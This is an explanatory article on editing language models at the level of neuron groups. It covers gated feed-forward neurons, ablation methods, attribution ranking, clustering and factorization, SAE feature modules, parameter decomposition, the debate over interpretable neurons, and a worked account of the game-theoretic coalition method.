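# Editing language models by groups of neurons

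## What a neuron group is and what editing one means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a piece of text, from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Model editing means changing chosen weights after training to alter one behaviour, such as a wrong fact or an unwanted habit, while leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged. Developers more often alter a finished model by training it further (fine-tuning), which changes many weights by small amounts without producing a list of what changed.

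An editor has to decide which part of the network to change, and the right unit is an open question. One candidate is a neuron group, a set of neurons (the model's small computing elements) that an editor treats as a single unit. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues proposed this idea in *Hedonic Neurons* (2026), after devising a game-theoretic search for neurons that work together. They call the groups it finds coalitions.

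### The feed-forward layer, neuron by neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. A block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update in block $i$ as

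$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier layer can add a vector that stands for Texas, and a later layer can pick that vector up and add one for Austin. Since layers only ever add, a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

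The neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. Most recent models use a gated version of it, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Let $h$ be the vector that enters the layer, a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The layer multiplies $h$ by two matrices, the up projection and the gate projection:

$$u = W_{\text{up}}\,h, \qquad z = W_{\text{gate}}\,h.$$

It then passes each gate value through a nonlinearity, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Multiplying the result by the up values, entry by entry, gives the activations, and a third matrix, the down projection, turns these into the layer's output:

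$$g = \text{SiLU}(z) \odot u, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,g.$$

Neuron $i$ is the $i$-th channel of this computation. It consists of row $i$ of the up projection, row $i$ of the gate projection and column $i$ of the down projection. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so with $w_i$ for column $i$ the last step becomes

$$m = \sum_i g_i\,w_i.$$

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, writes the layer's output in the same form. Because this output is a sum, deleting neuron $i$ subtracts exactly $g_i w_i$ from it, and deleting a group $S$ subtracts $\sum_{i \in S} g_i w_i$, leaving the other terms unchanged. Neurons in the same layer do not take one another's outputs as input, so if two of them interact, the interaction must arise in later layers, which respond nonlinearly to the total.

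If a neuron's gate value is 2 and its up value is 1.5, then SiLU(2) is about 1.76, the activation is about 2.64, and the neuron adds 2.64 times its output column to the residual stream. With an up value of −1.5, it subtracts the same amount. With a gate value of −5 and an up value of 1.5, the activation is only about −0.05, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a hypothetical neuron whose gate responds to "a verb comes next" and whose up weights and output column both stand for the word *review*, so it strengthens *review* only where a verb is due.

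The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It pushes the model towards the token *John* in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only on negative activations, so it adds its column with the sign reversed. An editor who looked only at the column would conclude that the neuron pushes the model away from *John*.

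### Four units of editing

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 entries and each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 32 such layers, with no bias terms. Each neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, each feed-forward layer has about 176 million, and the model has 458,752 neurons. Ten neurons make up about 0.07% of one feed-forward layer.

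| Unit | How many in one layer | Weights that one edit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 176,160,768 | 1 |
| Neuron | 14,336 | 12,288 |
| Group of ten neurons | about 10³⁵ possible groups | 122,880 |
| Direction in the layer's output | unlimited | 58,720,256 (the whole down projection) |

Changing a single weight alters how strongly one neuron responds to one entry of the residual stream, or how much it adds to one entry. This is very precise, but hardly any single weight has a meaning an editor could state. Changing a whole neuron is meaningful, because setting its column to zero silences it in every context and halving the column halves its influence. An editor can do the same to a neuron group, or retrain only the group's weights and freeze the rest.

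A direction differs from a neuron group because it need not line up with any neuron. Suppose a unit vector $v$ in the residual stream represents a concept, and an editor wants the layer to stop writing along $v$. Replacing every column $w_i$ with $w_i - (v \cdot w_i)\,v$ does this exactly. Unlike a group edit, which changes a few neurons a lot, this changes nearly every neuron in the layer slightly.

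### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers turned to directions because many neurons looked unusable as units. These neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern over several neurons, and the patterns share neurons.

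Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a toy example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at zero means "dog", A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple", and so on. The drawback is that "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". Sharing neurons is an even bigger problem for an editor, because deleting A damages several concepts at once.

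Researchers disagree about how well this describes modern language models. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one model have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places the compression in the residual stream instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations tend to share one theme, but that the theme is less clear when weaker activations are included. An editor who names a neuron after its top examples and then deletes it therefore removes its weaker uses too. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This helps with reading a model more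 than with editing its weights, because a neuron can serve one concept in one text and another in the next, and a change to its weights applies to both.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for separating mixed concepts. It is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B turned each vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, eight times as many. Ideally, a passage about the fourth Gospel would activate a feature for the Gospel and a passage about password cracking would activate a different one, even though the same *John* neuron fires for both.

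Each SAE feature corresponds to a direction. The features belong to the SAE rather than to the model, so someone who wants a permanent edit still has to translate the feature into changes to the model's weights. The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, which leaves an unexplained error.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA, and three kinds of ablation

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for groups in models that they had fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

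$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} A B^{\top}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Chowdhury and colleagues set $r = 8$. For the up projection of one Llama 3.1 8B layer, this means training 147,456 numbers instead of 58.7 million.

Training only a few numbers can still change many neurons. With $r = 1$, $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single vector, and the up weights of neuron $i$ shift by a multiple of $B$ set by entry $i$ of $A$. The up weights of every neuron therefore move along the same line, some further than others. Chowdhury and colleagues accordingly saw little structure when they inspected the updates directly, so they searched for groups by other means.

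Ablation is the basic test of what a unit does. It removes the unit's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. The three common ways to do this can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on some prompt, averages 0.8 over a large body of text, and would have been 2.7 on that prompt with the neuron's weights from before fine-tuning.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 and takes away the whole contribution.
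- Mean ablation sets it to 0.8 and takes away only what is particular to this prompt.
- Resetting the neuron to its earlier weights gives 2.7 and takes away only the 0.3 that fine-tuning added.

Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation because a neuron may rarely output zero in normal use, in which case setting it to zero does some of its damage by giving the rest of the network an unusual input. Chowdhury and colleagues reset neurons to their weights from before LoRA, so their ablation results measure how much a group matters to the newly trained skill. The results don't measure what else those neurons do for the model, which an editor would want to know before deleting the group.

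The methods also differ in how easily they become permanent edits. Setting a neuron's column to zero makes zero ablation permanent, and copying back the old weights makes a reset permanent. A permanent mean ablation would need a constant vector in the layer's output, but the layers of Llama 3.1 8B have no bias terms to store it in.

### The proposal

The proposal to edit groups of neurons is one sentence in the introduction to *Hedonic Neurons*. After arguing that their method shows which groups a model depends on, Chowdhury and colleagues write that it "suggests future directions" for practical interventions, and name "model comparison, transfer learning, or modular editing at the coalition level" as alternatives to working with individual weights. The sentence did not change between the September 2025 preprint and the peer-reviewed version.

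The paper doesn't test any of the three interventions or spell out a procedure for them. Its experiments identify coalitions in three language models fine-tuned to score search results or compute simple text-matching statistics, ablate them, and follow them from layer to layer. The future work listed in its conclusion is about improving discovery through overlapping groups, attention layers and estimates that need less computation. On a natural reading, model comparison would mean finding groups in two models and working out which ones correspond. Transfer would mean carrying a group, or what it computes, from one model into another. Modular editing would mean removing, weakening or retraining one group while leaving everything outside it unchanged.

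There are decent reasons to expect groups of neurons to be better units to edit than single weights, mainly because neurons can work together. Suppose that two neurons both push the model towards a plural verb, and either is enough. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both makes the verb singular. Now suppose instead that neither neuron has any effect without the other. Ablating either one then removes the whole effect. In both cases the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, so an editor who tests neurons one at a time will misjudge the pair. Researchers in this area call the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects synergy.

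Real behaviours seem to involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much each contributes to the right verb form. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right form when every other neuron was set to its average value. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong also usually requires changing many neurons.

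Groups could also shorten the list of things to test. Chowdhury and colleagues found roughly 500 coalitions with more than one member in each layer, and a person could plausibly examine that many, but not 176 million weights. How much this helps depends on how well the search chose from the enormous number of possible groups. A group may also have a function that a person can name. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled single steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by manipulating them.

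However, groups may overlap. The coalition method puts each neuron in exactly one group, which Chowdhury and colleagues list as a limitation because neurons in early layers often have several uses. For example, the *John* neuron plausibly belongs both with neurons for hacking tools and with neurons for the New Testament, but a method of this kind can place it in only one group. If it were grouped with the hacking tools, an editor who deleted that group to make the model safer would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospels, and the list of groups would not show this risk. Larger groups make the problem worse because each added neuron has other uses.

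The groups may also be products of the search, because a procedure that puts every neuron in some group, even a group of one, will return groups from any network, including one that has learned nothing. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They measured digit purity, the share of the most common digit among the 128 images that activate a group most. In one layer, purity averaged 0.88 in the trained network, 0.20 in an untrained network and 0.23 in one trained on shuffled labels. The last two are about what random groups of neurons scored in the trained network. So the search still produced groups in the two control networks, but they were much less pure. Chowdhury and colleagues report no such control for the language models, which are the networks someone might actually want to edit.

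## Ways of sorting neurons into groups

An editor who wants to change one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons to choose from. The quickest way to form a group is to score every neuron for its effect on that behaviour and keep the top few hundred. Other methods, such as the game-theoretic search for coalitions, group neurons by patterns in the activations or the weights, and the editor has to find out afterwards what each group does.

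### Ranking neurons by attribution score

The simplest score is the size of a neuron's activation on relevant prompts. It needs no training or gradients, but a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Ablating each neuron in turn measures the effect directly, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of units. Ablating every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs of the model.

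Gradients give an estimate for all neurons at once. Let $m$ be the quantity the editor cares about, such as the model's score for *have* minus its score for *has*. Let $v$ be a neuron's activation on "The secretaries near the cars" and $v'$ its activation on "The secretary near the cars". The attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

One backward pass through the model gives the derivative for every neuron, but the derivative is only the slope at one point, and the model's response may curve. Suppose again that two neurons both push towards a plural verb and either is enough. A small change to one has almost no effect, so both can score near zero and be missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe gradient scores as a first screen, to be followed by real ablations.

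Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the slope at several points between $v'$ and $v$. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and still found the scores less accurate than those from a method called RelP. RelP needs one pass. It replaces the model with a linear stand-in that matches it on the prompt at hand, and takes the gradient of the stand-in:

- Where the model rescales a vector by its overall size, RelP treats the size as a constant.
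- SiLU multiplies a gate value $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and RelP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.
- Attention takes a weighted average over positions, and RelP treats the weights as constants.

The gated multiplication needs a further rule, because without one the credit would double at each gated layer on its way back through the model. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1.5 has an activation of 2.64. With $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ held constant, the gate value gets credit for 2 × 0.88 × 1.5 = 2.64. The up value gets credit for the same product, so the total is 5.28, twice the activation. RelP halves both amounts so that they add up to 2.64.

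Arora and colleagues compared these scores in their verb agreement experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, with 300 sentence pairs for scoring and 40 other pairs for testing.

With integrated gradients, circuits (sets of units that reproduce a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations, before the down projection, than when they were entries of the layer's output. They were smaller even though the layer has 14,336 neurons and its output has only 4,096 entries, because a neuron's column in the down projection generally has nonzero values in all 4,096 entries. A contribution that is one number among the activations therefore becomes thousands of numbers in the output.

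Arora and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, which is that the activations form a privileged basis. The nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, which makes training more likely to align useful quantities with single channels. The output has no such preferred axes, because rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

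Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features, and reduced the number of neurons needed for verb agreement to about 200. Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives when Arora and colleagues scored single sentences instead of pairs, with $v'$ set to zero. Single-sentence scoring is useful for behaviours that have no obvious opposite to pair with, but it selects different neurons. For example, a neuron that signals that a verb is due responds about equally to *secretary* and *secretaries*, so $v - v'$ is close to zero and paired scoring leaves it out. Single-sentence scoring can rank the same neuron near the top, and deleting the group could then damage the model's handling of verbs in general. Paired prompts are therefore safer where an editor can write them.

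A ranked list also mixes neurons with different roles. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons above their threshold. They picked out 23 with informative machine-written descriptions and sorted these by hand into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Then they multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any cluster except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

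These are strong effects for such small groups, but the clusters leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and a factor of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and makes it four times as large, which is a much bigger intervention than deletion. The experiment is good evidence that the clusters can control the answer, but weaker evidence that deleting one would remove its step. Arora and colleagues say the field still needs a principled way to cluster neurons.

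### Clustering neurons that are active together

Co-activation clustering needs no target behaviour. The analyst runs the model on a large body of text, records every neuron's activation at every token, and computes the correlation between each pair of neurons. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 103 million pairs, which is manageable. A standard clustering algorithm then puts neurons with similar activity in the same group.

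Grouping neurons that fire together can combine neurons that do unrelated jobs. A neuron that promotes French words and one that tracks accented letters will both fire on French text, even if later layers use them for unrelated purposes. The algorithm can also separate neurons that do the same job, which is worse for an editor. Suppose one neuron marks a plural subject when the subject is a pronoun, and another does so when it is a noun. They rarely fire at the same time, so the algorithm puts them in different groups. Deleting one group then removes the behaviour from some sentences but not others.

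Comparing neurons' outputs can help group them. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Two neurons with similar output columns and activations of the same sign could therefore plausibly belong in the same group, even if they are in different layers and never fire together.

Clusters can also reflect the text more than the network. Words that occur together produce correlated activations even in an untrained network, so an untrained copy is a useful control here too. A related effect occurs in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward layers, called experts. Neurons in these experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that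 the neurons in two such models looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm, instead of the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of the apparent order came from sorting the inputs.

### Factorizing activations into weighted groups

Clustering usually gives each neuron one group. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization lets a neuron belong to several, with a different weight in each. The analyst arranges the recorded activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

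$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted neuron group, and each entry of $Y$ is the strength of one group on one token. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, so the analyst can build a token's activations only by adding groups together. The entries of $Z$ can be positive or negative because activations can.

One method gives each neuron a weight in each group, so groups can share neurons. For example, three neurons could have weights (2, 1, 0) in a "weekday" group and (0, 1, 3) in a "weekend" group, with the middle neuron belonging to both. The token *Tuesday* uses only the weekday group, so its activations are (2, 1, 0), and *Saturday* uses only the weekend group, so its activations are (0, 1, 3). Arora and colleagues mention a version of this method by Shafran and colleagues as compatible with their own approach. In that work, amplifying a group for days in general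 raised the scores of all seven days, while amplifying the group for one day raised that day's score and lowered the other days' scores. Weekdays and weekend days shared neurons, as in the example.

A factor also translates neatly into a weight edit. If $z$ is one column of $Z$, scaled to length one, an editor can remove its pattern from the layer by replacing the down projection with

$$W_{\text{down}} - (W_{\text{down}}\,z)\,z^{\top}.$$

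The output column of neuron $i$ changes in proportion to its weight $z_i$, so neurons outside the group don't change. In the toy example, removing the weekday pattern completely cancels the activations for *Tuesday*. It also changes the effective activations for *Saturday* from (0, 1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.8, 3), because the groups overlap. An editor can see this overlap in $Z$ before making the change.

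The analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance. The algorithm starts from random values and can produce different groups each time, so a group is trustworthy only if it reappears in repeated runs. In practice, factors may also give small weights to thousands of neurons, so the editor has to pick a cutoff. Because the factorization is fitted to reproduce activations regardless of their effect, a group can account for much of the activity but have little influence on the model's answers.

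### Linking SAE features into modules

The same idea works with SAE features in place of neurons. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran a handful of prompts, recorded which features were active together, and linked those features into modules. They looked for modules that stand for concepts, such as a country or a word, and modules that stand for relations, such as "capital city of" or "translation into a given language".

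Ablating a module changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced counterfactual answers. For example, if the question is about the capital of France, amplifying a module for Japan should change the answer from *Paris* to *Tokyo*. Deng and colleagues also amplified a concept module and a relation module together and got answers that combined the two changes. In the same example, amplifying the Japan module and a module for currencies should give *yen*. This result is the most relevant to modular editing because it suggests that someone can change the concept in a question separately from the relation.

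Most concept modules appeared from the first layer, while the more abstract relation modules were concentrated in later layers. An editor would therefore start with the later layers to change how a model looks up capitals without changing its information about France. Deng and colleagues also found that modules captured a concept or relation more completely than single features did, without being less specific.

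Modules built from SAE features share the SAE's problems. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a model's predictions get when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations at a single layer. With the best SAEs of the time, next-token prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that it is hard to convert a drop in performance into computing power accurately. Steering can avoid most of this damage by adding only the change in a feature to the model's own activations. A permanent edit is harder, because editing a module with features in ten layers could require modifying ten whole down projections.

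### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which are what an editor wants to change in the end. Stochastic parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}.$$

In an up projection, $v_c$ is the direction that the piece reads from the residual stream, and $u_c$ lists how strongly the piece drives each neuron. Each piece is thus a weighted group of neurons that share an input, and it can be deleted by subtracting $u_c v_c^{\top}$ directly from the matrix.

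Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so training has to select a useful set. For every input $x$, a small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and penalizes both changes in the model's output and high importance. If a piece has an importance of 0 on some input, removing all or part of it, in random combination with other pieces, must therefore have little effect on the output. This makes it hard for the auxiliary network to assign low importance to two large pieces that merely cancel each other.

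The training takes a lot of compute. Each piece of an up projection in Llama 3.1 8B takes 18,432 numbers, so a decomposition with as many pieces as the layer has neurons would hold about 264 million numbers, four and a half times as many as the matrix. The method also decomposes the up, gate and down projections separately, so someone still has to work out which pieces belong together.

Linsefors notes that VPD, a later parameter decomposition method, found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in feed-forward layers. One would expect more subcomponents than neurons if these layers packed many more concepts than neurons into their weights. Linsefors also argues on theoretical grounds that superposition throughout the network would create too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression.

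### The dispute over single neurons

An editor can build groups by examining neurons and picking the relevant ones if most neurons have one clear job. Otherwise, even a well-chosen group will contain unrelated functions. Anthropic (2023) was pessimistic, writing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Measurements at the time supported this view. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

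On this view, an editor should work with directions or SAE features and treat a group of whole neurons as a rough tool at best. Knowing the target well would not help predict which other concepts an edit would damage.

Cammarata now thinks this reading was wrong, and that most apparent mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and then the phrase *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy* at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, with modern architectural improvements. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model size and training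 data.

This would make side effects easier to foresee. Deleting a neuron for the *Titanic* would also weaken some associations with sea voyages and steam engines, and an editor could test for those. A group could still be unsafe to edit. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 7% of neuron poles (one sign of a neuron's activation) have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. If 3% were not understood and poles were independent, a group of ten neurons, which has twenty poles, would have a 46% chance of containing at least one that nobody understands. Cammarata warns that the estimates depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what counts as one job.

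According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of a leading model's workings at under 0.01%. The report also gives Cammarata's new explanation of the neuron for cats and cars, which is that both contain a V shape. That may well be true, and it makes the neuron easier to understand, but deleting the neuron would still damage the model's recognition of both cats and cars.

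*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The paper also traces which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorts these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode, though some were polysemantic. Modes are more useful for grouping neurons than lists of example texts because they show what the rest of the network does with a neuron.

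The 2.9% result doesn't mean that a few neurons are enough. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted the neurons each model had to keep. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Qwen3, that number rose from 31,000 to 187,000. The 200 neurons for verb agreement are compatible with this because they reproduce one narrow preference, not everything the model predicts. In a larger model, an editor has more active neurons to search at every token, and there are more neurons that a group might interact with.

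Shone and Dunlap fall between these camps. They use the J-lens to interpret a neuron by what it writes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging the model's gradients over many token positions. Interpreted this way, the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. An editor could then see why a neuron belongs in a group, but would have to change many neurons to alter one fact, and each change would also affect related knowledge.

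Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether such reading is good enough to act on. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable neurons thus seem better for steering a behaviour than for covering every case of it. Removing a behaviour requires that coverage, so an editor who chooses a group by reading probably also needs a ranking or an ablation test to find the missing neurons.

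### Choosing a method

Attribution ranking is the obvious method to try first for a narrow behaviour that an editor can capture in pairs of prompts. It takes little compute, works directly on the model's own neurons, and has the clearest demonstration so far, on verb agreement. The top few hundred neurons are only candidates. The editor still needs to sort them by role and ablate several at once to find neurons that compensate when others are removed.

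Clustering and factorization suit someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, such as an auditor surveying a layer. Factorization is usually better for editing because it lets groups overlap and shows the overlaps. Feature modules are a good option for steering a model while it runs if a good SAE already exists, particularly for facts that combine a concept with a relation. They are poorly suited to making a small permanent change to the weights.

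In principle, parameter decomposition suits permanent changes best, and it also applies to attention layers, which have no neurons to rank. The training it requires is hard to justify for a single edit, but the same decomposition could serve many edits to one model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, forecasts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a model. He expects them to use parameter decomposition for attention and methods that find multi-dimensional subspaces for the residual stream, and he considers feed-forward layers already fairly sparse and tractable.

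## The coalition method, worked through and checked

Chowdhury and colleagues score every pair of neurons in a layer for how well the two complement each other, then use an algorithm from game theory to divide the whole layer into groups. This method looks directly for neurons that depend on one another, whereas attribution ranking finds neurons that affect a behaviour and clustering finds neurons that are active together.

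### Neurons as players in a hedonic game

A hedonic game is a model of how groups form when each player cares only about who else is in its group, as students do when they choose flatmates. Each player ranks the groups it could belong to. An outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group.

If two students in different flats would both rather live with each other than with their current flatmates, they can move out together, so the partition is unstable. Let $\pi(i)$ be the group that contains player $i$, and let $u_i(S)$ be the value of group $S$ to that player. The group $S$ blocks the partition if

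$$u_i(S) > u_i(\pi(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A partition is core stable if no group $S$ blocks it. A group blocks only if every member gains, so it isn't enough for one player to gain by moving.

In the coalition method, the players are the neurons of one feed-forward layer. Neurons have no preferences, so the researchers calculate $u_i(S)$ from the model. Chowdhury and colleagues justify the game by an analogy with natural selection. Training keeps changes that reduce the error, and many neurons are useful only in combination, so neurons that help one another should survive training together. This is a decent reason to look for such groups, but training doesn't search for a core-stable partition, and a network could work well without a meaningful one.

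A neuron in a layer of 14,336 could belong to $2^{14{,}335}$ groups. That is too many to list the neuron's value for each one, so the method builds these values from scores for pairs of neurons.

### Two ways to score a pair

The simpler score is orthogonal co-activation (OCA). With $w_i$ for the output column of neuron $i$ and $\rho$ for the correlation between two neurons' activations, it is

$$\phi_{\text{OCA}}(i,j) = \big(1 - |\cos(w_i, w_j)|\big)\,\rho(a_i, a_j).$$

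Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 score 0.72 if the cosine between their columns is 0.2, and 0.09 if the cosine is 0.9. The score is higher for neurons that fire together but write in different directions.

In practice, OCA is probably close to plain correlation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.012, which would make the first factor about 0.99. A trained model's columns aren't random, but the factor can only matter much for the minority of pairs that write similar vectors. So the concerns about clustering by co-activation also apply to OCA.

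The other score, pairwise ablation synergy (PAS), compares joint and separate ablations. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score for an input $x$, and let $\ell_{-i}(x)$ be the score after resetting neuron $i$ to its weights from before LoRA fine-tuning. Then

$$\phi_{\text{PAS}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x) - \ell_{-i}(x) - \ell_{-j}(x) + \ell_{-ij}(x)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues compute $\ell$ by applying a copy of the model's final scoring head to the residual stream immediately after the layer under study, instead of using the model's final output. They do this because they want groups whose neurons interact at that layer. To save computing time, they estimate PAS by multiplying second derivatives by the changes fine-tuning made to the two activations.

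PAS is positive when two neurons depend on each other and negative when they back each other up, as two small cases show. Suppose the task score is 1 only if both neurons work. Resetting either neuron or both gives 0, so PAS is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Now suppose either neuron is enough. Resetting one changes nothing and resetting both gives 0, so PAS is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Chowdhury and colleagues also read a positive PAS as synergy, but they say this means the joint ablation changes the output more than the separate ablations combined. Their formula implies the reverse, since PAS is positive in the first case, where the separate drops add up to 2 and the joint drop is 1.

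Both scores tend to separate neurons that back each other up. OCA is low for neurons that write the same thing, and PAS is negative for neurons that can replace each other. An editor who deletes one coalition may therefore leave its backups in other coalitions, and the behaviour could survive.

The sign of PAS also depends on whether the neurons raise or lower the score. If two neurons together lower a passage's score from 0 to −1 and neither changes it alone, PAS is −1, even though the effect depends on both neurons just as much as in the first case. Two neurons that jointly detect irrelevant passages would therefore look redundant.

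Pair scores can also miss larger sets of backups. If any one of three neurons is enough, resetting two of them changes nothing, so every pair scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the method omits higher-order interactions.

### The search on six neurons

The value of a group to a neuron depends only on the neuron's best partners in it:

$$u_i(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{Top}_k(i,S)} \phi_{ij}.$$

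Here $\text{Top}_k(i,S)$ contains the $k$ members of $S$ with the highest pair scores with neuron $i$, and Chowdhury and colleagues set $k = 3$. Values of this kind suit an algorithm called PAC-Top-Cover, which one of the paper's co-authors, Yair Zick, had earlier helped to develop for top-responsive hedonic games, the class in which a player judges a group by its best partners there. It works as follows:

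1. Draw many small random sets of neurons from those not yet in a coalition.
2. For each neuron, find the sampled set with the highest value, and draw arrows from the neuron to its best partners in that set.
3. Look for a closed group, in which every neuron can reach every other by following arrows and no arrow leads out.
4. Make this group a coalition, remove its neurons, and start again with the rest.

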